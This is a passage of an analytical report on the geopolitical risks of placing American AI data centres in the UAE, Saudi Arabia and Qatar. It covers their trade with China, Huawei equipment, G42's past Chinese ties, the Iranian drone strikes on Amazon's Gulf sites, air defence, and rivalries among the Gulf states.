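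Washington gets more influence over a host from benefits it must keep renewing than from titles. Saudi Arabia is waiting for interceptors and F-35s, and in the UAE, G42's licence-free access to chips comes up for renewal in April. Both countries have more reason to worry about a delayed shipment than about losing a title.

The UAE and Washington had the same enemy in the war, so the UAE's conduct then is weak evidence of whether it would honour OpenAI's contract if it wanted the chips for itself.

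Formal ally status should carry almost no weight in predicting whether a host will leave compute under its owner's control. The executive order on Qatar's security deserves a little weight in predicting whether the host will be attacked, because a country that wants to avoid war with the United States might hesitate before striking Doha. Even that depends on the president of the day, who may respond to an attack with only a statement.

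## Trade with China and Chinese technology

All three states trade more with China than with the United States, in both imports and exports. None of the American titles and agreements requires them to give up that trade. Beijing might threaten the trade to make a host act against an American data centre, and Chinese equipment in the host's networks might give Chinese spies a way in.

### How much each state trades with China

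The Saudi and Qatari figures in the table are International Monetary Fund data for 2025, as given in the European Commission's *European Union, Trade in goods with Saudi Arabia* (2026) and *European Union, Trade in goods with Qatar* (2026). The Emirati shares are for 2023 and come from *United Arab Emirates*, a fact sheet by Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT). The value of Emirati trade with China is for 2024 and comes from World Trade Atlas, a website that uses a French research institute's trade database. The UAE column is therefore only roughly comparable with the other two.

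| | Saudi Arabia (2025) | Qatar (2025) | UAE (2023 unless stated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods trade with China | about $116 billion | about $27 billion | about $101 billion (2024) |
| China's share of exports | 14.8% | 28.0% | 10.3% |
| US share of exports | 3.9% | 1.5% | below 4.1% |
| China's share of imports | 27.5% | 23.9% | 19.8% |
| US share of imports | 8.0% | 17.1% | 6.9% |
| Main goods sold to China | Crude oil, plastics | Liquefied natural gas, oil | Crude oil, gas |
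| Main goods bought from China | Machinery, electrical equipment | Machinery, electronics | Phones, computers and machinery, partly for re-export |

The import shares look less alarming when compared with Europe's. China supplied 22.2% of the goods the European Union imported from outside the bloc in 2025, not far below its share in Saudi Arabia and Qatar. The Gulf states differ from Europe in their exports. The EU sent 21% of its exports to the United States and 7.5% to China, while Qatar sent 1.5% to the United States and 28% to China. The United States produces its own oil and gas, so it has little need for what the Gulf sells.

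Much of the UAE's trade with China is in goods bound for other countries. Dubai's ports and free zones receive goods from Asia and send them on to Africa, Europe and the rest of the Middle East. Ibrahim, writing in the Abu Dhabi newspaper Aletihad, describes this role as central to trade between the UAE and China. According to figures from Dubai Protocol, a Dubai government department, the UAE re-exported $226 billion of goods in 2025, equal to about two-fifths of its non-oil imports. *阿联酋贸易指南（2025 年）* (2025), a guide by China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, lists phones and computers among both the UAE's ten largest imports and its ten largest exports, although the country is not known for making either.

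This makes the size of the UAE's trade with China hard to measure. CEIC's *United Arab Emirates Total Exports to China* records only $9.3 billion for 2023 because it leaves out oil. Hong Kong's trade with the UAE, which the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Economic Cooperation* puts at $48.95 billion in 2025, is usually counted separately from mainland China's. Adding it would raise the Chinese total by almost half, but it would count some goods twice because Hong Kong is also a re-export port.

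The re-export trade could also help smugglers move AI servers from the Gulf to China, hidden among the computers that pass through Dubai every day. American licence conditions prohibit such diversion, but enforcing them depends on someone detecting it, and customs officers open few boxes because the port is designed to move goods quickly.

### What the war changed

In August 2026 Saudi Arabia sold China goods worth 7 billion riyals ($1.9 billion), or 8% of its exports that month, according to DataSaudi's *People's Republic of China*. In 2025 China took 14.6% of Saudi exports, according to Arab News' *Saudi non-oil exports jump 18.9% to $97bn in 2025*, or about 14 billion riyals a month. Sales to China were about half their 2025 monthly average, while total Saudi exports were only about a tenth below theirs. Imports from China had fallen by more than a quarter. One month is thin evidence,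 but shipping routes may explain the drop in sales. Much Saudi crude now leaves from the Red Sea, which is well placed for European buyers, but tankers from there to China must either pass the Houthis or take a much longer route.

Emirati trade held up better. China remained the UAE's largest partner in the first half of 2026, with non-oil trade of 180.7 billion dirhams ($49 billion), Dubai Media Office reported. That was about 9% of all Emirati non-oil trade and somewhat less than half of the 2025 total with China, which had passed $100 billion for the first time. In April, with the war paused by a ceasefire, the crown prince of Abu Dhabi took a delegation to Beijing, where the two sides announced 24 deals, Gulf News reported. The UAE was deepening its trade with China in the same months that its air force was bombing Iran alongside the Americans.

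Qatar's 2025 figures are out of date because the war has since interrupted its trade with China. Its exports had already fallen by a quarter that year, and its gas can reach China only through the Strait of Hormuz. Qatar must have lost a larger share of its sales to China than the UAE or Saudi Arabia, though how much is unclear.

### How trade could become pressure on a data centre

Beijing could press a Gulf government to cut off an American AI company, or to let a Chinese one use its chips. It could threaten to stop buying the host's oil or gas, withhold goods the host needs, or stop supporting Chinese equipment already installed there. The threat would work only if the loss hurt the host before it found another buyer or supplier.

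Oil is the weakest of these levers, because it is easy to redirect. If Chinese refiners refused Saudi crude, they would have to buy oil that other customers now use, and Saudi Arabia could probably sell to those customers within weeks, at some discount. A 10% discount on everything China bought from Saudi Arabia in 2025 would cost the kingdom about $4.6 billion a year, or 1.5% of its export income, which is less than it can lose in a bad month in the oil market.

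Gas takes longer to redirect because Qatar sells much of it under contracts that run for decades, including 27-year deals with the Chinese state companies Sinopec and CNPC, and a buyer elsewhere needs terminal space and a reason to drop its present supplier. The same 10% discount would cost Qatar about 2.8% of its export income, nearly twice the Saudi proportion. But in a boycott Chinese customers would also lose contracted gas, and they have good reason to want more gas while the strait is largely closed. Oil, gas and minerals made up 76.3% of what China bought from the Middle East in 2025, according to PHBS Think Tank, a research group at Peking University's business school in Shenzhen.

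Beijing's stronger lever is its exports. Large transformers, grid batteries and solar panels are hard to replace, at least at Chinese prices and in Chinese quantities. Abu Dhabi is building a solar and battery plant meant to supply a steady gigawatt day and night, and chose Chinese companies to provide the panels and batteries. If China held back deliveries, the UAE could turn to Korean or American battery makers, but the work might slip by a year or more. That would slow new data centres but have very little effect on those already running on gas power.

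If Chinese suppliers stopped supporting installed equipment, this could indirectly hurt a running data centre, because the companies that run the Gulf's mobile networks also connect its data centres to the outside world. A network that runs on Huawei equipment needs Huawei's spare parts and software updates, and would get less reliable over months without them. A data centre's owner can reduce the risk by leasing fibre that avoids Chinese equipment, if the host's carriers offer any.

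China has used trade this way against several countries. In 2017 South Korea let the United States place a THAAD missile defence battery on land supplied by Lotte, a Korean retailer. China shut dozens of Lotte's shops and stopped group tours to South Korea. In 2020, after Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of Covid-19, China put heavy tariffs on Australian barley and wine and stopped taking its coal. Australia's coal and barley exporters found other buyers fairly quickly, but its winemakers suffered for years. Despite these losses, South Korea kept the battery and Australia did not withdraw its call. That is some comfort to an American company, but both countries had defence treaties with the United States, and none of the three Gulf states has one.

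There is no well-documented case of China punishing a Gulf state through trade, though it has had occasions to do so. Under American pressure, the UAE stopped work on a suspected Chinese military site in 2021, and G42 gave up its Chinese investments in 2024. Trade between China and the UAE kept growing and reached a record in 2025. Either Beijing thought a trade threat would fail, or it thought it had lost too little to justify a quarrel with a country with a useful port.

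Beijing could also offer rewards, but so far it has had few that compete with American chips. Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that Huawei had offered customers in the UAE and Saudi Arabia low thousands of older AI processors. Washington had offered the UAE up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year.

### Huawei in the three states

Huawei, the Chinese telecoms manufacturer that the US government regards as a security threat, supplies mobile operators in all three countries. In the UAE, Etisalat, the larger of the two operators, chose Huawei for its 5G network in 2019. In 2023 Huawei opened a group of data centres in Riyadh that rent computing power to Saudi customers. The Chinese company Alibaba sells cloud services in Saudi Arabia through a joint venture with the Saudi operator STC, and has had a data centre in Dubai since 2016. Both Qatari operators have bought from Huawei, but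 Chinese cloud companies have a smaller presence in Qatar than in the UAE or Saudi Arabia.

The risk Huawei equipment poses to an AI company depends on where it sits. A Huawei mast near an American data centre cannot read encrypted traffic between the owner's buildings. It might reveal when the traffic rises and falls, or which engineers' phones are on site, which would help someone choose whom to approach or blackmail. Huawei equipment in the carrier's core network is a greater risk, because anyone who controlled it could cut the connection. Stealing model weights would still require a way into the owner's systems. Huawei denies that it spies for Beijing, and nobody has published evidence that China has used Huawei equipment in the Gulf to spy.

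### The F-35 dispute and Khalifa port

Washington has already tried to make the UAE choose between Huawei and an American product. In its last weeks, the first Trump administration agreed to sell the UAE 50 F-35 fighters in a package worth about $23 billion. The Biden administration continued with the deal but wanted assurances that China could not obtain the aircraft's secrets. American officials worried, among other things, that a Huawei network around Emirati air bases could collect data on the jets, and in 2021 they pressed the UAE to remove the company's equipment within about four years. According to Bloomberg, the Emiratis answered that they would need five to seven years and an affordable replacement.

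In December 2021 the UAE suspended talks on buying the F-35, citing technical requirements, restrictions on how it could use the aircraft, and cost. The Emirati statement did not name Huawei, which was one cause among several. The UAE kept Huawei equipment in its telephone network and ordered 80 Rafale fighters from France that same month.

The other dispute of that year concerned Khalifa port, north of the city of Abu Dhabi, where the Chinese state shipping company COSCO runs a container terminal. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2021 that American intelligence agencies believed China was secretly building a military facility there, and that work had stopped after American officials intervened. Anwar Gargash, the Emirati president's diplomatic adviser, confirmed in December that the UAE had halted the project because of American concerns, but said his government did not think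 the site was military. Leaked American intelligence documents, which the Washington Post described in April 2023, suggested that work had resumed.

China's purpose at the port remains unproven, but the Emirati government's actions are better established. It stopped the work when Washington insisted, disputed the reason, and, if the leaked documents are right, let construction resume once attention had moved elsewhere. An American company might expect the same pattern over a Chinese tenant in a data centre. The government would respond to a specific complaint from Washington, but somebody would have to keep checking afterwards.

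All three states have also bought Chinese missiles or armed drones, and the UAE has joined BRICS, the group of large non-Western economies that includes China and Russia. Neither fact has much bearing on data centres.

### G42, Alat and Humain

G42 is the hardest case because it had close ties to China and now owns the buildings where OpenAI will work. It worked with Huawei and, during the pandemic, with the Chinese genetics company BGI. Its investment arm held shares in Chinese technology companies, including TikTok's owner, ByteDance. American intelligence agencies warned that G42 could pass sensitive technology to China, according to The Decoder's *Saudi Arabia founds AI company "Humain"*.

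In December 2023 G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that the company could not work with both sides and was phasing out Chinese hardware. By February 2024 it had sold its Chinese holdings, and Microsoft invested in April. The Biden administration gave G42 limited access to American chips on condition that Microsoft controlled the hardware. According to The Decoder, G42 could sell Microsoft's services that ran on the chips but could not operate the machines itself. By May 2025 G42 was asking for full access.

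G42's break with China may have been only partial. The fund that held its Chinese investments reportedly passed to Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment company linked to Sheikh Tahnoun. If so, G42 reduced its own ties to China while the same circle of people kept much of their stake in Chinese technology. This arrangement is enough to satisfy a rule about which companies may buy chips, but it is less reassuring about a crisis, in which Sheikh Tahnoun would decide for everyone in the circle.

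Saudi commitments on Chinese technology are newer and mostly verbal. Alat, a state company that aims to invest $100 billion in AI hardware by 2030, has Chinese partners. Its then chief executive, Amit Midha, said in 2024 that it would divest from China if Washington asked. Tareq Amin, who runs Humain, has said that his company will not buy Huawei equipment. His pledge covers only hardware and does not apply to the rest of the kingdom, where Huawei runs a cloud business in Riyadh. In 2025 the chief executive of Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, said that it was running a model by the Chinese company DeepSeek in its data centres. A Chinese model on a Saudi server does not directly endanger an American company nearby, but it does mean that Saudi engineers work with both Chinese and American systems.

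Qai is about a year old and has no comparable ties to Chinese suppliers to cut, so there is little in its record to judge.

### Does exposure make a host unreliable or careful?

Critics of the Gulf deals argue that a government that does this much business with China cannot be trusted with American chips. Alasdair Phillips-Robins of the Carnegie Endowment warned in 2025 that the United States might lose control over the future of AI to political systems it could not trust, according to The Decoder. The UAE kept Huawei even though it lost the F-35 as a result, and it may have let the work at Khalifa port resume. G42's Chinese holdings moved to a sister company.

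The opposite argument is that a host under suspicion has more to lose from a leak, so it guards the chips more carefully. G42 gave up profitable Chinese investments before it received most of the chips it wanted, and accepted American control of the hardware. Humain made its promise about Huawei while it was seeking licences. A host with no history of Chinese ties would not have had to prove itself in these ways.

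Part of the evidence for the second view is weak. The UAE has made the most commitments, but Washington also asked the most of it, so the commitments may reflect American pressure more than Emirati caution. And a government that sincerely wants to protect the chips can still fail if people who would steal them already work in its telephone exchanges and shipping companies. Chinese equipment and staff therefore raise the risk of leakage whatever the government intends.

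The availability of substitutes best explains the Emirati choices. The UAE could do without the F-35 because France sold good fighters, but G42 dropped its Chinese partners because no other company sold AI chips as good as Nvidia's in large numbers. If this explanation is right, all three governments will keep Chinese companies away from American compute for as long as they want more American chips, and the trade figures in the table are a poor guide to their conduct. Saudi Arabia buys a larger share of its imports from China than the UAE does, yet nothing in the record suggests that this made Riyadh less careful with American chips.

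The account is less reassuring in a takeoff, when the host might care less about the next shipment. For access to the chips already installed, China could also offer more than its present trade is worth. It could offer cheap energy equipment for a decade, or a share in whatever its own AI companies produced. If it only wanted to inspect the machines secretly, it could ask for that as a favour, which the host might hope to hide.

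In that case, trade would matter more as a cover for such a favour than as a threat. The UAE is the most exposed, because so many Chinese goods, ships and companies already pass through it, and because one man has authority over both national security and the landlord. Saudi Arabia hosts a Chinese cloud industry but has fewer valuable American machines within its reach. Qatar depends the most on Chinese customers but has the least Chinese technology around its planned sites. Beijing could put pressure on Qatar's gas income, but would find it harder to reach the chips there unnoticed.

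## Regional rivalries and attacks on data centres

Iran can attack American data centres directly, whereas China would have to work through a host government to reach them. Iranian drones damaged three Amazon sites in the UAE and Bahrain at the start of the war. Nine months later, those strikes are still the best evidence of how an AI site would fare under attack.

### The strikes on Amazon

Amazon divides each of its cloud regions into availability zones, separate clusters of data centres that back one another up. It had three zones in the UAE and three in Bahrain. Accounts of the attacks differ on the date, partly because Amazon's notices use Pacific time, twelve hours behind the UAE. Two websites that track outages kept copies: IsDown's *Increased Error Rates* (2026) has the Emirati notices and Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) has the Bahraini ones. In Emirati time, they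 give this sequence:

- 1 March, about 4:30 pm: Objects struck a data centre in one Emirati zone and started a fire. Another notice puts the loss of power there half an hour earlier.
- 2 March, about 10 am: Amazon reported faults in Bahrain and, three minutes later, new faults in the UAE. Within an hour it confirmed that a second Emirati zone had lost power.
- 3 March, about 4:20 am: Amazon attributed the damage to drones for the first time, after a day and a half of notices about a "localized power issue".

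The attacks came on 1 and 2 March Gulf time, although it was still 1 March in Seattle when the second Emirati zone failed. Drones hit two Emirati facilities directly and damaged one in Bahrain by striking close to it. Kahn (2026) counted all three as struck in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, and 404 Media attributed the fires to missiles in its headline, *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. Amazon's account is more reliable on both points.

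IsDown lists more than 90 Amazon services that the attacks disrupted in the UAE, from basic storage to SageMaker, which customers use to train and run AI models. At the end of April, 37 services still had problems, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). Several Emirati banks also had outages in early March. The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026) reported that it was then unclear whether the damage to Amazon's data centres had caused them. Reuters later reported, citing one person familiar with the situation, that the damage had affected some banking operations.

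Amazon designs its storage service to survive the complete loss of one zone, and the service did so on 1 March. When a second zone failed the next morning, customers could no longer reliably store or retrieve data. Nobody could start new machines anywhere in the region, even in the zone still running. Amazon's control panel also broke down, which made it harder for customers to move their work elsewhere.

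Backup zones work well when failures are independent. If each of three zones had a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on a given day, two would fail on the same day about three times in a million days. But an enemy who can hit one zone can usually hit another the next day, because Amazon keeps a region's zones within about 100 kilometres of each other so that they can copy data quickly.

Emirati law made the outage worse for some customers. Government agencies, banks and hospitals often have to keep their data inside the country, so they could not legally restart in Europe and had to wait (Christian 2026, *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*).

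Amazon's estimate of the recovery time grew from "multiple hours" on 1 March to at least a day on 2 March and several months by 30 April. On 15 September, 28 weeks after the first strike, it gave up on recovering data held only in the first Emirati zone or only in Bahrain, where it had lost a second zone in April. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, quotes Amazon as promising its next update on Bahrain in early 2027. Pingoru had marked the Bahrain incident as resolved on 21 April, so a closed status notice does not show that the building has been repaired.

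Amazon was also still working on the other two Emirati zones in September. One of them had run normally in early March. Amazon gave no reason for the zone's later problems in the notice copied on StatusGator's *Monitoring Dashboard*.

Amazon owns and runs its data centres in the UAE, but when one caught fire, the local fire brigade cut its power, including the generators, and Amazon had to wait for permission to restore it. The brigade probably acted properly. But a host country that wanted to keep a data centre offline after an attack could use the same powers and give the same explanation, and the owner would have trouble proving that the explanation was false.

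An AI company would lose less data than Amazon's customers did, because it can cheaply keep copies of its model weights elsewhere, but it would have more trouble replacing the computing power. Most of Amazon's customers restarted in other regions, where Amazon had machines for them. The company that rents Stargate UAE's first phase would need a quarter of a million H100-equivalents to do the same, and during a takeoff nobody would have that many idle.

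### Iran's threats against AI sites

Iran's Fars news agency claimed that Iran had attacked the Bahrain site to find out how such centres support American military and intelligence work, Kahn reported. The American military does run some work on Amazon's cloud, including intelligence tasks that use Anthropic's AI model Claude. But Iran also had a motive to describe an attack on servers used by banks and delivery apps as a military operation.

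By mid-March the war had affected only a handful of the Gulf's 233 data centres, according to the research firm DC Byte (cited in Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown*, 2026). Amazon owned three of the damaged ones, which suggests that Iran targeted the company deliberately. DC Byte saw no systemic weakness in the Gulf's data centres, but it made its count before Amazon lost the rest of its Bahrain cloud region.

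On 31 March the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's most powerful military force, threatened 18 American companies. Thubron's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* lists Nvidia, Microsoft, Intel, Apple, Google, Meta and Oracle among them, and reports that the Guards warned employees to leave their workplaces. Days later Iran threatened to annihilate Stargate UAE. In July the Guards claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main Bahrain site with cruise missiles, in retaliation for an American strike on an unfinished nuclear power plant. Nobody confirmed the claim, and the site had already been offline for months.

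The latest threat came on 30 November, when Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, told CNN that if Trump restarted the war, Iran would target the AI data centres American companies are building in the region. Gulf News' *Trump signals caution on fresh strikes* quotes him saying, "The heart of the US economy is now right under our feet". He predicted a crisis worse than the Great Depression.

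Rezaei greatly exaggerated the damage he could do. Stargate UAE would cost about $30 billion if OpenAI's partners finished all of it, and Amazon alone plans to spend $220 billion this year, mostly on infrastructure, according to *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). But his threat also puts pressure on the hosts. If Iran will spare the data centres as long as Washington does not attack, a host that has spent billions on them has another reason to urge restraint. The threat should become more effective as the sites grow, and most effective in an AI takeoff, when losing them could decide who leads.

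### What else Iran hit

In October, Reuters reported 135 attacks by Iran and its allies on 84 infrastructure sites in Iraq and the six Gulf monarchies. The conflict monitor ACLED, using different criteria, counted 172 attacks on non-military infrastructure in the six monarchies by 30 July. The table below shows ACLED's ranking of the countries, as given in Anadolu's *How the Iran war expanded from military targets to critical infrastructure*, beside damage that Reuters documented. The Reuters details come from its October investigation and a summary in UA.News' *Reuters: Iran and allies attacked at least 84 Gulf sites*.

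| Country | Attacks, by ACLED's ranking | Damage that Reuters documented |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | Most, with Kuwait | At least 19 attacks on Fujairah port; a gas complex and an aluminium plant that need a year or more of repairs |
| Kuwait | Most, with the UAE | Eight attacks on the airport |
| Saudi Arabia | Fewer than the UAE and Kuwait | Five of the nine largest refineries, three oil-processing centres and three pipeline pumping stations |
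| Bahrain | Fewer than the UAE and Kuwait | Repeated attacks on the airport |
| Qatar | Among the fewest, with Oman | Two cooling units at the Ras Laffan gas complex; a gas-to-liquids plant that needs a year or more of repairs |

Qatar suffered some of the worst damage from relatively few attacks. Two strikes destroyed two of the units that liquefy its gas, and replacing them will take years. The number of attacks on a country is therefore a poor guide to how much a data centre's owner could lose there. One accurate strike on a cluster's only large power transformer would do more harm than a dozen that hit the surrounding desert.

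Iran seems able to make such a strike. Some of the equipment it hit was only a few metres across or hidden from satellites under a roof. An attacker would need specialist knowledge to recognise what the equipment was for. Ryan Stephens, a former US Marine who coordinated air strikes for special operations, reviewed the findings for Reuters and saw precision, skill and patience in the choice of targets.

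In at least 34 official statements, Gulf governments blamed the damage on debris from weapons they had intercepted. But fourteen experts and people familiar with the industries told Reuters that debris was unlikely to have caused most of the damage to critical equipment at dozens of sites. Data centre owners should treat a host's account of an attack with some caution, because a government that wants to reassure investors has a motive to describe hits as accidents.

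### Distance, air defence and supply

The table below compares four places where American companies might run AI compute. The flight times assume a drone flying at 185 kilometres an hour, about the speed of Iran's widely used Shahed-136.

| | Abu Dhabi | Doha | Riyadh | Oxagon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from Iran | A little over 200 km | About 250 km | About 600 km | Well over 1,000 km |
| Drone flight from Iran | About 1 hour | About 1½ hours | Over 3 hours | 6 hours or more |
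| Main American base nearby | Al Dhafra | Al Udeid | Prince Sultan | None |
| Sea supply | Gulf ports, or Fujairah and the outer coast | Only through Hormuz | Ports on either Saudi coast | Red Sea |
| Undersea cables | Gulf and outer coast | Gulf only | Either coast, over land | Red Sea |

Defenders stopped most of what Iran fired. Soliman (2026) reports in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* that Iran had launched 2,201 ballistic missiles and 5,208 drones by 6 May, of which 150 missiles and 253 drones got through. He concludes that defending AI data centres is "eminently feasible at present".

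That conclusion is too comfortable for any single site. About 5% of the drones got through. If each drone in an attack has a 5% chance, independently of the others, then the chance that at least one of *n* drones hits is

1 − 0.95^*n*.

The chance of at least one hit is 40% with 10 drones, 64% with 20, and 92% with 50. A site with its own defences might cut the share that gets through to 1%, which would lower the chance with 20 drones to 18%. A hit would not always shut down the site, but Iran could also send a second wave.

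Soliman says data centres could be protected by giving the large ones their own air defences or by relying on the national system that covers cities and bases. The calculation favours dedicated defences for anything as large as Stargate UAE, though they would draw on the same short supply of interceptors. Guns and jammers can stop some drones without using up Patriot interceptors.

Burying the buildings would also help, and the UAE is considering underground and blast-resistant designs, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. Semafor puts the cost of building a data centre underground in the United States at more than $2,000 per square foot, so a million square feet would cost over $2 billion. That looks affordable next to the $30 to $50 billion that Soliman estimates for a gigawatt of compute. But some of the cooling equipment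 must stay in the open air to release the chips' heat, and a drone can still reach it there.

Undersea cables matter most for data centres that serve foreign users, and serving them is a large part of the commercial case for the Gulf. Soliman estimates that a data round trip between the Gulf and South Asia takes 25 to 40 milliseconds, compared with 150 to 200 from the American east coast. Seventeen cables pass through the Red Sea, Kahn notes, and others reach the Gulf through Hormuz. Fighting now endangers both routes. In September 2025, months before the war, damage to cables near Jeddah slowed traffic on Microsoft's cloud between Asia and Europe.

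The UAE's data traffic can bypass the Strait of Hormuz because cables land at Fujairah, on the country's outer coast. Saudi Arabia has cable landing points on both coasts and its own land network between them. Qatar depends on cables in the Gulf and on fibre that crosses Saudi territory, so it has the weakest connection of the three.

Fujairah also gives the UAE a port outside the strait, but Iran has attacked it more often than any other site Reuters named. After a strike on 4 May, the port's exports of refined oil almost stopped for a month. An attack on oil terminals might leave container cranes working, but after 19 attacks a shipowner may still refuse to unload a transformer there.

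Chips arrive by air, and Iran and its allies have also repeatedly hit airports in the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Bahrain. They struck Kuwait's airport two days after a repaired terminal reopened. Qatar is not on that list, which gives it a small advantage.

### Is western Saudi Arabia safer?

Oxagon appears to have the best location in the three states for an American data centre. A drone launched from Iran would spend six hours or more in the air, most of it over Saudi territory, which gives defenders time to find it. Ships from Europe and America can reach the coast through the Suez Canal without passing Hormuz or Yemen.

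But Iran's allies can attack Saudi Arabia from other directions. On 10 September a strike on three pumping stations shut the pipeline that carries Saudi crude to the Red Sea, and it took 11 days to restore the flow. Saudi Arabia blamed Iranian-backed groups in Iraq. On 10 October an attack on Riyadh's main airport killed at least 13 people, according to Reuters, and the Houthis claimed responsibility. One Saudi airport came under attack four times in a week that month.

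Oxagon is roughly 1,400 kilometres from the nearest Houthi territory. The Houthis have reached targets in Israel that are farther away, so distance alone would not protect the site. It would still be harder to hit than Jeddah, which is about 700 kilometres from Houthi territory and which their missiles reached in 2022. Ships bound for Oxagon from Asia must pass the Yemeni coast or sail around Africa, so equipment bought from China or South Korea is the most likely to arrive late.

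The conflict with the Houthis may be easier to settle than the one with Iran, because the Houthis want things that Riyadh can give them. Gulf News reports that their terms, which Oman passed on, include a full ceasefire, open airports and seaports, renewed oil exports, a prisoner exchange and the use of oil revenue to pay public salaries across Yemen. The Houthis claim that Saudi Arabia has not engaged with the proposals. A truce in 2022 stopped most of their attacks on the kingdom for years, and another could do the same without a deal between Washington and Tehran. If the war between the United States and Iran resumed, though, Tehran would probably press the Houthis to break the new truce.

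Western Saudi Arabia is probably the safest location in the three states, but its advantage is smaller than its distance from Iran implies. An owner trying to reduce the risk would do better to choose a site with its own air defences than the one farthest from Iran.

### The blockade of Qatar

The three hosts have also quarrelled among themselves. On 5 June 2017, Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Bahrain and Egypt cut ties with Qatar. They accused it of supporting terrorism, which Qatar denied, and closed their airspace and ports to it. Saudi Arabia shut Qatar's only land border, which much of its food had crossed. The four governments then demanded, among other things, that Qatar close the broadcaster Al Jazeera and a Turkish military base and reduce its ties with Iran. Qatar refused, and the blockade lasted until January 2021.

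A data centre in Doha would probably have survived the blockade that Saudi Arabia, the UAE and others imposed on Qatar in 2017. Qatar found new shipping routes through Oman within weeks and had the money to pay for them. It kept exporting gas with American partners such as ExxonMobil. The UAE kept buying Qatari gas through an undersea pipeline that feeds Emirati power stations, since a cutoff would have hurt both sides. American aircraft kept flying from Al Udeid air base.

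But the routes Qatar relied on would be much worse for an AI company now. Qatar's airliners flew over Iran, and no American company would send Nvidia chips that way. Supplies sent via Oman reached Doha by sea through the Strait of Hormuz. The gas pipeline to the UAE starts at Ras Laffan, so Iranian strikes there can also threaten the gas supply to Emirati power stations.

The quarrel started in May 2017, when hackers planted false remarks attributed to the emir on the website of Qatar's state news agency, and his neighbours used them against him. The Washington Post reported that July that American intelligence officials believed the UAE had arranged the hack, which the UAE denied. If the officials were right, the UAE has already attacked Qatar's systems, and a rival's AI company would be a more valuable target than a news site.

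Trump praised the blockade on Twitter the day after it began, while his secretaries of state and defence tried to calm the dispute. He later changed his mind, but the blockade lasted three and a half years, even though Qatar hosts the largest American base in the region. A company with compute in Doha could not have counted on the White House to reopen the border. The defence agreement that Saudi Arabia and Qatar signed in November 2026 makes a repeat less likely, at least between those two countries.

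### The Saudi-Emirati rift

The quarrel between Saudi Arabia and the UAE is more recent. They had fought on the same side in Yemen since 2015, but came to support different factions. In December 2025 southern separatists backed by the UAE seized much of Hadramawt, a province that borders Saudi Arabia. On 30 December Saudi aircraft bombed the port of Mukalla to destroy what Riyadh described as an Emirati arms shipment for the separatists. The UAE denied sending them weapons. Yemen's Saudi-backed government gave Emirati forces 24 hours to leave, and the UAE announced it would withdraw its remaining troops.

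Two months later Iran was firing at both countries. A common enemy gave them a reason to put the quarrel aside, but the UAE has stayed out of the defence pacts that Saudi Arabia has signed since.

Saudi Arabia could hinder Stargate UAE without attacking it. Most direct flights from Europe to Abu Dhabi cross Saudi airspace, and the main alternative passes over Iraq and down the Gulf, within easy range of Iran. Saudi Arabia also controls the UAE's land route to Red Sea ports and the overland fibre that could replace damaged cables. In 2009, after a dispute over a planned Gulf currency, new Saudi checks left thousands of lorries queuing at the Emirati border. A few weeks of such checks would delay spare parts but probably have little other effect on a running data centre.

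The UAE has fewer ways to hurt an American site in Saudi Arabia, because the kingdom has two coasts and borders six Arab countries besides the UAE. The UAE's best option would be to work through Washington, where it has had more success than the Saudis in obtaining chips.

### Rivalry for AI business

The three governments also compete for the same American companies. Since 2024 Saudi Arabia has generally refused government contracts to foreign companies whose regional headquarters are elsewhere, a rule aimed largely at Dubai. Soliman reports that in May the Emirati ambassador to the United States, Yousef al-Otaiba, told a Washington audience that his country was "all in on American tech" and was not hedging. Saudi Arabia and Qatar, which have kept more distance from the war, would find it harder to make the same claim.

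Competition between the Gulf hosts mostly helps American owners. A host that mistreated one American company would lose the next order of chips to its neighbour, and distance or climate would not explain the loss. Christian counts three new cloud regions planned in the Middle East, two of them in Saudi Arabia and none in the UAE. Amazon has also committed $5 billion to an AI hub in Saudi Arabia.

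A government can compete by damaging its rival's reputation. Riyadh might pass Washington a report that Chinese engineers had visited an Emirati data centre, or Abu Dhabi might do the same to Riyadh, and the Commerce Department could hold up shipments while it investigated. There is no public evidence that any of the three has done this with chips. During an AI takeoff, a false report would be easy to make, and the rival's American tenant could lose its lead after a delay of even a few weeks.

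## When each government has refused Washington

All three governments have refused Washington something it wanted. Those disputes are the nearest available evidence of how each government behaves when American interests clash with its own, though none of them was about an AI data centre.

### Refusals before the war

| Case | What Washington wanted | What the government did | How it ended | American-owned property |
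|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil embargo, 1973–74 (all three) | Normal oil supplies while it armed Israel | Stopped selling oil to the United States | The Arab producers lifted it after five months, once American mediation had begun to move Israeli troops back | Riyadh made a mostly American-owned company enforce the embargo |
| Prince Sultan Air Base, 2003 (Saudi Arabia) | No known request | Agreed that American aircraft would leave | American forces returned in 2019 | Untouched |
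| Oil cut, October 2022 (Saudi Arabia) | A month's delay | Refused | Producers began raising output in April 2025 | Untouched |
| Al Dhafra, 2024 (UAE) | Freedom to launch strikes on Iraq and Yemen | Demanded notice of each strike | Washington moved aircraft to Qatar | Untouched |
| Arms for a Sudanese militia, since 2023 (UAE) | An end to the supplies | Denied sending any | Unresolved | Untouched |
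| Hamas office, November 2024 (Qatar) | Expulsion of Hamas's leaders | Suspended its mediation but kept the option of hosting them | Qatar was mediating again within about a month | Untouched |

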